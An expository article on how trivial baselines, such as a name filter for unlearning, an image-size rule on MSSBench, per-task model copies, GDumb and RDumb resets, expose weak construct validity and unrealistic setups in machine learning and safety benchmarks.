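# Trivial Baselines and Unrealistic Problem Setups in Machine Learning Safety Benchmarks

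## What is a trivial baseline, and why run one?

A trivial baseline is a system so simple that its success casts doubt on what a test measures. Researchers run one to examine the test itself. One example comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data. In a test called TOFU, researchers start with a language model that has learned facts about invented authors and try to make it forget some of those authors. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) left the model unchanged and added a filter that searched for the authors' names. The filter held back nearly all the answers that should have disappeared, even though the model had forgotten nothing.

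### Benchmarks as small models of larger problems

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets plus a metric, which a research community takes to represent some task or ability and adopts as a shared standard for comparing methods. The task is the particular version of a problem that the dataset contains, and the metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a single score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) extends this definition to tests in which people interact with the system.

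The practice became common in speech recognition and machine translation from the mid-1980s, with data from IBM and money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams trained on the same public data and sent their entries to a referee for scoring. The tasks were narrow and practical, so it was fairly easy to see whether a test resembled the work the system was meant to do.

A benchmark is a small model of a larger problem, and its results carry over only if the simplifications keep the difficult part. A wind tunnel, for example, lets a designer of racing bicycles test each change to the handlebars without holding a race. It leaves out the hills, potholes and other cyclists but keeps the air moving past the rider, which is what matters for the test. Benchmarks do not always keep the part that matters. Raji and colleagues cite the complaint of Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher,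 that legions of people in her field had chased the best classifier of irises or mushrooms with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

Researchers call the match between a test and what it is meant to measure *construct validity*. No simple procedure can establish it. A trivial baseline can't either, since it only catches certain kinds of bad benchmark, but it often takes no more than a few lines of code.

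A trivial baseline usually exploits something in the problem setup, which is everything the benchmark fixes in advance: the data, the information and resources a system may use, the score, and the threat model. A threat model describes who might misuse or attack a system, what access they have and what they may try. (NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks similarly, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.) Whether a method counts as a solution can depend on the threat model. For example, Thaker and colleagues assume a user who only sees the model's outputs and asks honest questions. A filter may be enough against that user, but it is useless against someone who has a copy of the model.

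A setup can also make a problem too easy by supplying oracle information or allowing shortcuts. Oracle information is correct information that would be unavailable or hard to get in real use. A shortcut is a cue or rule that lets a model score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions such as real use.

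### Ordinary baselines and trivial ones

Most baselines in machine learning papers are meant to show how much a new method improves results. A baseline may be last year's method, a simple regression, or a rule that always guesses the most common answer. The author expects it to do worse and treats the gap as the measure of progress.

A trivial baseline is a system that, by construction, lacks the ability a benchmark claims to measure. If the benchmark does measure that ability, the system should score about as well as guessing. If it scores much better, points can be earned without the ability. Whether a system is trivial therefore depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. For example, a program that classifies single sentences by the words in them is a respectable spam filter, but it is a trivial baseline for judging whether one sentence follows from another, because it is given only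 one of the two.

The cases in the literature fall into roughly four kinds, and each exposes a different assumption.

A trivial baseline can keep something the setup assumes a learner cannot keep. In continual learning, a system must learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. In *Model Zoo*, Ramesh and Chaudhari (2021) trained a separate small network for each task, stored them all, and beat existing methods by more than 10% on one image benchmark. This result exposed the assumption that a learner has no room to save its old models.

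*Using information that the setup supplies.* Ramesh and Chaudhari's networks cannot tell which of them should answer for a given test image. They succeed because the benchmark provides a task label, a marker of the task that each item belongs to. Here the doubtful assumption is that deployment would provide the label too. (The same system appears under both headings, and there is nothing odd in that: a setup can be too strict about storage and too generous with information.)

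The chat portion of MSSBench, a safety benchmark, pairs a photograph with a user's request, and the model must recognise when the scene makes the request dangerous. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) found that a rule that labels an image unsafe if either side is longer than 640 pixels is right in 82.3% of cases. The benchmark's users had to assume that no surface cue of this kind gives the answer away.

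Some trivial baselines ignore the input, and their scores undercut the assumption that a system must respond to the input to score well. On R-Judge, where a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides which are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690 out of 1 on the headline metric, higher than five of the 21 models compared in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a general test of customer service agents.

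### Half a sentence pair, and one line of code

Two papers did much to make this kind of check familiar, and neither concerns safety.

One example comes from natural language inference, where a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). For SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, crowd workers read premises and wrote a hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have been right about a third of the time.

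| Test set | Always the commonest label | Classifier that never sees the premise |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same sources as the training data | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, different sources | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The middle column is an ordinary baseline and shows where the scale begins. The right-hand column is the trivial one.

The crowd workers' wording gave away the answers. They often used negation to write false sentences, so *nobody* and *never* pointed to contradiction. To write true sentences, they tended to replace a specific word with a general one. For sentences that were possible but not certain, labeled neutral, they tended to add a purpose or a cause. This made the sentences longer, and half of all SNLI hypotheses of twelve words or more were neutral. The instructions probably encouraged these habits. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through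 a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence, and *animal* and *outdoors* were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

To see how far such cues had inflated published results, Gururangan and colleagues tested three leading models on only the items that the premise-blind classifier got wrong. The best model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on the full SNLI test set to 72.7% on these items. The models had learned less about inference than their full-test scores suggested, though they had presumably learned something, since 72.7% is still far above the one third expected from guessing.

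Gururangan and colleagues mention earlier work on a story-completion test, where models that read only the endings had matched the state of the art. The inference result also held beyond the first two datasets. Poliak and colleagues, working in parallel, found that hypothesis-only models beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019). Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't help much either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes the same experiment on three datasets written by language models, where classifiers that never saw the premise again did well. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on the crowd-written SNLI, which suggests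 that language models share patterns that differ from those of crowd workers.

The other paper, *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020), is about anomaly detection in time series, or finding the abnormal moment in a sequence of measurements such as readings from a spacecraft. Wu and Keogh wanted a definition of "trivial" that anyone could check, so they call a problem trivial if one line of standard code in MATLAB, a language for numerical work, solves it. The line may use basic operations such as a mean, a maximum or a difference, but not a ready-made learning algorithm.

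Their main target was a collection of 367 series from Yahoo, the most cited benchmark in the field. The one-liner they tried measures how much the series changes at each step and raises a flag when the change is unusually large:

$$|x_t - x_{t-1}| > u\,m_t + c\,s_t + b$$

Here $m_t$ and $s_t$ are the average and standard deviation of recent changes over a window of $k$ points. The switch $u$ is 0 or 1, $c$ is the weight on $s_t$, and $b$ is a constant. A second version drops the absolute value, so only upward jumps count. Together, the two versions solved 316 of the 367 series (86.1%), about as good as most published results on the collection. A fixed threshold $b$ was enough for 193 series.

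Wu and Keogh used the known labels to search by brute force for values of $k$, $c$ and $b$ that solved each series separately, so nobody could deploy the result as a detector. It does show that a very simple boundary between normal and abnormal exists in most of these series, which is all the definition requires. The search solved 65.7% of the 67 series of real data and about 91% of the 300 synthetic ones.

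Wu and Keogh use a thought experiment to show why such a result matters. Suppose a deep network tells two mosquito species apart in photographs with 97.8% accuracy, and then someone does it perfectly with one line of code. People would suspect that one species' pictures were JPEG files and the other's were GIFs, and they would trust the network somewhat less until its developers had ruled that out. The image-size rule on MSSBench is a real example of very nearly the same situation.

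Besides triviality, they also objected that in some of the NASA series, more than half the test data is a single stretch marked as abnormal, whereas in most real settings anomalies are rare almost by definition. This setup would be unrealistic even if no one-line solution existed.

They offered a replacement, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive, but *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) points out that it covers only series with a single variable. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025) looks at anomaly detection more broadly and reports that checking each feature for extreme values is still competitive with the best deep learning methods on current benchmarks. Yet this check fails on a case as simple as an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because no single value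 is extreme. *PaAno* (2026) attributes an "illusion of effectiveness" among sophisticated detectors to common ways of adjusting scores and tuning thresholds.

### Why it matters more in safety

If a safety benchmark overstates how safe a model is, someone will likely drop a precaution, and the false result can be used to justify deploying the model. The failure that follows may be rare, slow to appear, or hidden until an attacker looks for it, whereas users of an overrated translation model find out when they read the translations. Barrios and Barrios write that scores like those on MSSBench guide deployment, and Wang and colleagues start from a developer who compares candidate models on one safety score. Both describe how people use scores in general, not a particular release that went wrong, so the argument rests more on what could happen than on a record of harm. Inflated scores can also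 do damage beyond a single product. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, lists misdirected research and poorly grounded policy among the consequences of weak construct validity.

Safety tests may also be easier for a trivial system to pass. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, note that an ordinary benchmark measures how well a model performs, while a safety benchmark measures its potential to cause harm. GPT-5 can therefore score worse on safety than the far weaker GPT-2, which can't help anyone design a weapon. A system that can't do anything will score very well on a test that counts only harmful outputs.

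Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% cover only risks that the designers had named in advance. They warn that this emphasis can create unwarranted confidence. A benchmark may also fail to measure the very risk it is named after, and running a trivial baseline can give reason to suspect this.

Some of the best evidence on trivial baselines comes from general machine learning. A survey of safety research by Dan Hendrycks and his co-author includes several problems that the wider field already knew well. Yu and colleagues likewise argue that many familiar failures of machine learning should be recognized as safety concerns. Their clearest example is distribution shift, where a model performs worse on data unlike its training data, which is a hazard in a self-driving car. Yet they found that only five of the 210 benchmarks brought well-documented problems of this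 sort into safety testing.

Continual learning also matters for safety because developers keep updating models after testing them, and an update that erases an old skill could erase safety training too. However, its standard benchmarks mostly test ordinary image classification, so when a trivial baseline wins on them, the result is relevant to safety only where safety researchers use the same setup.

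## Why does keeping a copy of each model beat methods built to prevent forgetting?

Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, describe two obvious ways to update a model when new data arrives. A developer can fine-tune the model on the new data, but a neural network tends to adapt to the latest data and lose much of what it knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Or the developer can retrain on all the data collected so far, which works but takes more computation with every addition. Researchers look for continual learning methods that forget less than plain fine-tuning and need less computation than full retraining.

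To build the standard benchmarks, designers cut an image dataset into tasks of a few classes each, and the system trains on the tasks in order. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, give the two usual scores. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. After $T$ tasks, the average accuracy and the forgetting on task $j$ are

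$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}, \qquad f_j = \max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}$$

For example, if a model gets 90% on a task right after learning it and 60% at the end, it has forgotten 30 points.

### One small network per task

Ramesh and Chaudhari's Isolated baseline stores one network per task and never changes it afterward. The task label on each test image determines which network to load, so forgetting is zero by construction. But the networks share nothing, so a method that carries knowledge from one task to the next ought to do better.

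The main comparison used Split-miniImagenet, a set of 20 tasks made from a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection. Each method could pass over a task's data only once, which researchers call the single-epoch setting. Isolated's networks had 0.12 million weights each, and it replayed no old data. Its rivals included:

- EWC, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks
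- experience replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training data
- A-GEM, which also stores old examples but uses them only to correct updates that would make the model worse on them
- TAG, which uses gradients accumulated on earlier tasks.

| Method | Accuracy on each task when just learned | Average accuracy after all 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 62.4% | 46.7% |
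| EWC | 61.3% | 47.9% |
| A-GEM | 61.1% | 51.9% |
| Experience replay | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| TAG | 63.0% | 58.4% |
| Isolated, small networks | 65.8% | 65.8% |

Isolated beat every rival but TAG by more than 10 points, and it beat TAG by 7.4. On Coarse-CIFAR100, another set of 20 tasks, it scored 58.7% against 43.3% for TAG, the best of the rivals. (The paper's main results table lists A-GEM at 61.1% and replay at 64.0% on Split-miniImagenet. These match the middle column here, so anyone who copies them as final accuracies will overrate both methods.)

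The middle column shows where the gap comes from. The other methods learned each new task nearly as well as Isolated did, but then lost between 5 and 16 points as training went on. Sharing one network between tasks didn't visibly help them either, since a network that had already trained on many similar tasks learned the next one slightly worse than a blank network did.

Ramesh and Chaudhari explain the harm from sharing one model as competition between tasks. They prove a bound on the error for one task when a model trains on several together. One part of the bound shrinks as tasks are added, because there is more data, while another grows as the added tasks become less like the one of interest, because a network of fixed size must fit them all. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger. When they trained one network on a growing set of CIFAR-100 tasks, its accuracy on outdoor man-made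 objects dropped sharply with the twelfth task and improved again with the fourteenth.

Sharing data between tasks can help, though. Ramesh and Chaudhari's own method, Model Zoo, also adds a small network for each new task, but trains it on some earlier tasks as well, favouring those the system still gets wrong. At test time it averages the predictions of all the networks that trained on the relevant task. On Split-miniImagenet under the single-epoch rule, it reached 81.0% with all the old data available and 74.2% with a tenth of it. Averaging many Isolated networks gave only 67.3%, so most of the gain came from the other tasks' data. The benchmark's tasks therefore do contain information useful to one another, which the older methods had failed to use. Ramesh and Chaudhari suggest that a good continual learner should score at least as well as Isolated and as close as possible to a model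 trained on all the tasks at once.

The single-epoch rule looks doubtful too. When the small networks trained for many epochs, Isolated rose from 65.8% to 82.5%, so the rule lowered its accuracy about as much as forgetting lowered that of plain fine-tuning. A larger network rose from 40.2% to 86.3%. A benchmark that leaves every model this undertrained may be little help to a developer choosing a method when there is time to train properly.

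### What the copies cost

Isolated stores one network per task, so its storage grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and a fixed memory limit caps how many tasks it can handle. Ramesh and Chaudhari report 2.42 million weights for 20 tasks, or 121,000 per task. They list EWC and A-GEM at 1.6 million weights each, regardless of the number of tasks. Isolated is smaller than both up to 13 tasks and larger from 14 on. It needs 12.1 million weights for 100 tasks and 121 million for 1,000, which is about 480 megabytes at four bytes per weight.

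Counting only weights is unfair to Isolated, however, because A-GEM also stores between 5% and 10% of the training images. Each of Isolated's networks takes up about 484 kilobytes and an uncompressed CIFAR-100 image about 3, so a network takes as much storage as roughly 158 images, or 6% of a task's 2,500 training images. The two methods therefore add about the same amount of storage with each task, and there is little reason for a benchmark to allow one and forbid the other.

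If tasks never stop coming, any fixed limit on total memory will eventually rule out Isolated. How soon depends on the device and the size of the networks. A chip with one megabyte free could hold two of these networks. A server could hold thousands of them, but not thousands of copies of a large language model, since one copy of a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. These limits don't matter on a benchmark with 20 tasks and tiny networks.

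### Retraining from a small memory

Isolated gets by without old data because it keeps old models. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, in *GDumb* (2020), tried the opposite. Their system keeps a few old examples and no trained model at all. The name stands for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", and the algorithm is short:

1. Divide the memory, which has room for $k$ examples, by the number of classes seen so far. This gives each class a quota.
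2. When an example arrives, store it if its class is new or below quota. Otherwise throw it away.
3. If the memory is full, make room by deleting a random example from the class that has the most.
4. When someone wants predictions, train a new network from scratch on the stored examples.

A memory of 1,000 images thus ends up with about 100 from each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The thousands of other images in the stream have no effect on the final network. Prabhu and colleagues ran GDumb with the same training settings in ten benchmark setups that other researchers had used to test their own methods.

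| Setup | Examples stored | GDumb | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 500 | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 61.3% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with classes mixed between tasks | 500 | 45.8% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 17 tasks with task labels | 1,105 | 60.3% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 2,000 | 45.2% | 63.8% |

GDumb won most of the comparisons, and the losses are informative. With 2,000 images for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it has only 20 per class to train on, and it fell far behind methods that had learned from the whole stream. The way the benchmark divides the classes matters as well. In another CIFAR-100 setup, the system starts with 50 classes and then gets one more at a time. BiC, the method that had scored 63.8% on the 20-task version, scored 47.1% there, while GDumb scored 58.4%. (One version of a newer method, PODNet, still beat it with 61.4%.)

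GDumb shows that a system can do well on these benchmarks without learning continually. Where GDumb wins, training from scratch on the memory alone worked better than the rival methods, which also trained on data outside the memory. Prabhu and colleagues blame the simplified setups. They imagine a robot in a living room that meets familiar and unfamiliar objects in any order and has to notice when it doesn't know one. Most benchmarks instead present the classes in separate blocks, and all of them test only on classes the system has already seen.

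GDumb also postpones its computation. Its training took 60 seconds on one benchmark, against 449 for A-GEM and 5,238 for A-GEM's predecessor, GEM, even though GDumb ran on an older graphics card. But those 60 seconds cover only one training run. A robot that needs an up-to-date answer every minute would have to retrain every minute, and a benchmark that tests only at the end doesn't count the repeated training.

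Experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues on experience replay with a very small memory help to explain when the rest of the stream is worth using. At each step, the network trains on ten new examples and ten drawn at random from the memory. With one stored example per class, this raised average accuracy by 7 to 17 points over plain fine-tuning and EWC, depending on the benchmark. It also beat A-GEM with a memory of the same size, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100 with one example per class and by more than 5 points with 13 examples per class.

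Chaudhry and colleagues found that training repeatedly on the same few stored images improved the network's performance on the old tasks as a whole, though one might expect it to memorise those images and do badly on others. They suggest that the new tasks' data keeps the network from fitting the stored images too closely. The choice of images matters most when the memory is smallest. Random sampling from the whole stream sometimes left early classes with no examples, and scored about 3.5 points lower than a method that guaranteed one per class.

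This same replay method beat GDumb by 68.5% to 60.3% in the table above. Both methods stored only 1,105 images, 13 from each of 85 classes, so the gap of about 8 points roughly measures what replay gained by also learning from the images it didn't keep. Replay is almost as simple as GDumb, and unlike the methods that lose to GDumb, it makes real use of the stream.

### Resetting a model that updates itself

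In a related line of work, called test-time adaptation, a trained model keeps adjusting itself after deployment, using only the unlabeled inputs it receives. A camera system might adapt to fog this way. The best-known method, Tent, makes the model's predictions more confident by reducing their entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$. However, the model can also become more confident in wrong answers and then learn from them.

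*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines collapse as accuracy falling below that of the original, unadapted model. Its baseline restores the original model after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. Between resets, it adapts the model with ETA, an existing version of Tent that skips inputs if the model is unsure of them or if they resemble what it has already seen. Adaptation changes only a few settings in the network's normalisation layers, so the saved copy is small.

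Press and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). The usual test joined 15 kinds of image damage, such as blur and noise, into one sequence of 750,000 images, with an abrupt switch from each kind to the next. A run of CCC has 7.5 million images. It applies two kinds of damage to each image and gradually weakens one while strengthening the other. To keep the difficulty steady, they first measured an ordinary pretrained network's accuracy on each combination, using more than 463 million damaged images. They then chose paths through the combinations that keep that network's accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2%. Each of these levels has three speeds of change and three orderings, which makes 27 runs.

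| Method | Older, shorter test | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA does very well on the shorter test but is close to useless on CCC-Medium. RDumb is ETA with resets, so the resets account for the difference between ETA's 1.1% and RDumb's 38.9%. CoTTA collapsed even though it restores 0.1% of its weights at every step as a safeguard.

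EATA, which adds to ETA a penalty for moving away from the original weights, was the only leading method that didn't collapse in these runs. It did collapse when Press and colleagues replaced the network with a vision transformer, scoring 38.5% on CCC-Medium against 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb. A simpler technique, which only recalculates the normalisation statistics for each batch of images, stayed above the unadapted model throughout. It carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so errors can't build up. RDumb did worse than the unadapted model on CCC-Hard with one of the nine networks they tried, scoring 8.0% against 9.3%.

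Each reset discards useful adaptation along with the harmful kind, so accuracy drops and has to recover. Press and colleagues found that ETA needs about 200 updates to reach its best accuracy from a fresh start, a fifth of the time between resets. Resetting also requires choosing an interval. On held-out kinds of damage, resetting every 125 updates gave 42.1% accuracy, every 1,000 gave 46.7% and every 2,000 gave 46.4%. The exact interval seems to matter little as long as resets aren't too frequent, at least on this kind of data.

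Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, objects that a fixed schedule resets too early when nothing has changed and too late when the change is sudden. His version resets when the model's uncertainty looks unusual. It keeps a running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the entropy, and restores the original model when

$$\frac{|H(p_t) - \mu_t|}{\sigma_t} > k$$

On CCC-Medium, with runs of one million images, the entropy version averaged 44.2%, against 41.6% for RDumb. A variant based on shifts in the predicted classes averaged 43.8%. The gains came mostly from fast-changing streams. The entropy version gained 5.7 points at the fastest speed and 0.5 at the slowest. Moving the weights only part of the way back to the original gained almost nothing. Mishra's method still requires choosing a threshold $k$ instead of an interval, although all three values he tried beat the fixed schedule. His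 method improves on the baseline but does little to support the methods that lost to it, because it still relies on full resets to a saved copy.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, came to a similar remedy from another direction. Many adaptation methods, CoTTA among them, use two copies of the model. A student learns from a teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's:

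$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n$$

After $n$ updates, the share of the original weights left in the teacher is $\beta^n$. With the usual $\beta = 0.999$, that is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their mistakes. When Sójka and colleagues tested two of the training objectives on CCC without the methods' other safeguards, the students ended at 1.6% and 5.8% accuracy, below the unadapted model's 16.8%. Freezing the teacher at its original weights raised their accuracy to 27.2% and 31.8%.

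### Which limits are realistic?

Someone who designs a method to work without stored data or extra models can reasonably object that comparing it with these baselines is unfair. Whether it is unfair depends on which resources would be scarce in a real system, and researchers disagree about this.

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that strictly limiting the number of stored examples makes the problem more realistic and keeps it distinct from ordinary training on all the tasks together, where the complete datasets are available at every step. Verwimp and colleagues examined 77 papers from four major conferences in 2022 and 2023 and found that all but three also limited the number of stored examples. More than half never mentioned how much computation their methods required.

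Verwimp and colleagues think that limiting memory rather than computation is often the wrong way round. They cite an estimate that storing the main ImageNet dataset costs 66 cents a month, while training a model on it once costs about $500, as much as 63 years of storage. Of the five applications they discuss, only learning on small devices inherently has a tight memory limit. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with little memory or computing power, which has to adapt to a particular home without invading privacy by sending pictures back to the company.

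Privacy is the other common reason for banning old data, but deleting the data while keeping the model may not protect anyone, because people can sometimes reconstruct training examples from a trained network. In *Class Incremental Learning from First Principles*, Ashtekar, Zhu and Honavar (2025) add that a ban on stored data needs a clear line between data and models, and there isn't one. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, is a model that consists of its training data. They also point out that benchmarks often limit the number of stored examples but not the size of the model, and Isolated relies on that missing limit.

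They propose dropping the ban on reusing old data and instead setting limits on total memory and computation that fit the application. A social media company that sorts new posts already stores the old ones, so forbidding their use makes no sense, but retraining on all of them whenever a new kind of fraud appears would take too much computation. Such limits could disadvantage the specialised methods more than the baselines. Ashtekar and colleagues cite an analysis in which several well-known methods used more computation on ImageNet than retraining on all the data at every task would have.

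This seems the better approach because it shows which baselines are real competitors. A tight limit on total memory excludes Isolated once there are enough tasks. A limit on computation excludes GDumb if people need fresh predictions often. A ban on old data also excludes GDumb, but not Isolated. RDumb is hard to exclude with any plausible limit, since almost any device that can run a model can keep a second copy of a few of its settings.

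### Large pretrained models change the picture

The early benchmarks mostly used small networks trained from scratch, and they treated fine-tuning on one task after another, with no measures against forgetting, as the obvious failure. With large pretrained models, this method can work well. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used it on a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning, where it tries actions and receives a reward for success.

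| Method | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential fine-tuning | 81.2% | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Separate weights for each task | 79.6% | 92.4% | 88.4% |
| EWC | 66.1% | 82.6% | 86.6% |
| Training on all tasks at once | 85.8% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

Forgetting under plain fine-tuning stayed below 2% on all three benchmarks, and on the long tasks the model even got better at what it had learned earlier. The method in the second row, a modern relative of Isolated, comes within 2 points of plain fine-tuning on every benchmark and still beats EWC, but it is no longer the best. Separate weights have little advantage when there is almost no forgetting to prevent, and they can miss improvements on other tasks. Plain fine-tuning raised success on spatial tasks outside the training series from 51.5% to 57.1%, while separate weights left it at 51.5%.

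This result depends on combining LoRA, reinforcement learning and a large model. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition to it, $W = W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers. When Hu and colleagues trained all the weights instead, forgetting on the spatial tasks rose from 0.3% to 40.9%. When they replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of recorded examples, it rose to 78.7%. A small model with 12 million weights forgot 11.4% and ended with a success rate of only 13.1%. They explain the effect of reinforcement learning by noting that the model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly changes how often it does things it already does, whereas imitation can force it towards actions it would almost never have chosen.

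LoRA also reduces the memory needed for separate copies. For a model with 7 billion weights, the added matrices have about 100 million, so a developer could store around 70 sets in the space of one full copy. Memory is therefore a weaker objection to Isolated for large models than their size suggests, provided the added matrices are enough to learn each task.

Nobody has shown that an equally simple method works for every kind of change in language models. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, and found none that was best everywhere. On three unrelated subjects taught in sequence, GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights alone, gained almost 40 points on financial questions but lost nearly all of that gain when the next subject began. SDFT, which trains the model to stay close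 to its own earlier predictions, finished with all three subjects at or above their starting level.

The ranking changed on facts that had been revised between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA scored highest on the new facts but made the model worse at answering questions about unchanged facts. SDFT did even more damage, cutting its score on the unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning handled the revisions best among the methods that change weights, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the reward was mostly noise. Larger models might behave differently.

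The Wikipedia test also requires updating old answers, which Isolated was not designed to do. In the older benchmarks, correct answers for an early task stay correct, so a perfect copy of the old model gets full marks. But if a country has changed its president since the last update, the copy will name the wrong person.

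## How much of a score comes from information that deployment would not supply?

The Isolated baseline stores one network per task and relies on the task label that comes with each test image. If a real system would have to work out the task, that label is oracle information. Researchers can measure how much the label contributes to the score by running the same test with and without it. The same comparison works for other information, such as data from the test domain used to choose between models.

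### Three questions about the same pictures

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) divides continual learning into three scenarios. Its supplement illustrates them with a system that first learns cats and chickens, then dogs and ducks. The training pictures are the same in every scenario, and only the question at test time changes.

| Scenario | Question at test time | Mapping to learn |
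|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Cat or chicken? (For pictures from the second task: dog or duck?) | $X \times C \to Y$ |
| Domain-incremental | Mammal or bird? | $X \to Y$ |
| Class-incremental | Cat, chicken, dog or duck? | $X \to C \times Y$ |

$X$ is the set of inputs, $C$ is the set of tasks, and $Y$ is the set of answers within a task. The task is part of the input in the top row and part of the answer in the bottom row. In the domain-incremental case, the system does not have to identify the task, because both tasks have the same two answers.

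*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) tests how much this matters by comparing methods on all three versions of split MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The methods included EWC, which uses regularisation, and deep generative replay, which trains a second network to imitate old digits and mixes the imitations into the new training data.

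| Method | Task label given | No label, first or second of a pair? | No label, which of ten digits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Deep generative replay | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| Training on all tasks at once | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

EWC looks nearly perfect when it is given the task label, but without it, EWC does no better at naming digits than a network with no protection against forgetting. It scores about 20%, which is roughly what a system would score if it were always right about the last two digits and always wrong about the other eight. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) reports that EWC and a related method, VCL, classified only the most recent task correctly.

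Suppose a network has learned 0 and 1, and later 6 and 7, and is then shown a 1. EWC has protected the weights that separate 0 from 1, but no training step compared a 1 with a 7, because the two digits never appeared together. The network may answer 7, which it learned more recently. With a task label, only the outputs for 0 and 1 count, so being able to tell 0 from 1 is enough. Replay avoids the problem by putting old and new digits into the same training step.

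Farquhar and Gal found experimental support for this explanation. They trained networks without labels as before, but at test time blocked every output that didn't belong to the correct task. All the methods then did well. The networks could still distinguish the digits within each earlier task and lacked only a way to compare digits from different tasks.

Accuracy falls partly because choosing among ten digits is harder than choosing between two. This effect is small on split MNIST, where a network trained on all the tasks at once loses only 1.7 points. On CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks of ten classes, van de Ven and colleagues found that such a network fell from 78.8% to 49.8%, while EWC fell from 76.3% to 8.2%. Deep generative replay reached only 9.7%, compared with 37.6% for replaying 100 stored images per class. The good result for generative replay on MNIST therefore depends partly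 on how easy handwritten digits are to generate.

Sharp boundaries between tasks don't explain the result either. The supplement describes a version of split MNIST in which each pair of digits gradually gives way to the next and the first pair returns at the end. On this version, SI, a close relative of EWC, scored 98.6% with task labels. When it had to name the digit without them, it scored 42.7%, while plain training scored 43.1%.

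A task label is sometimes realistic. For example, someone who has learned several musical instruments knows which one they are holding. When the label is available, van de Ven and colleagues think a method should at least beat separate networks of the same total size.

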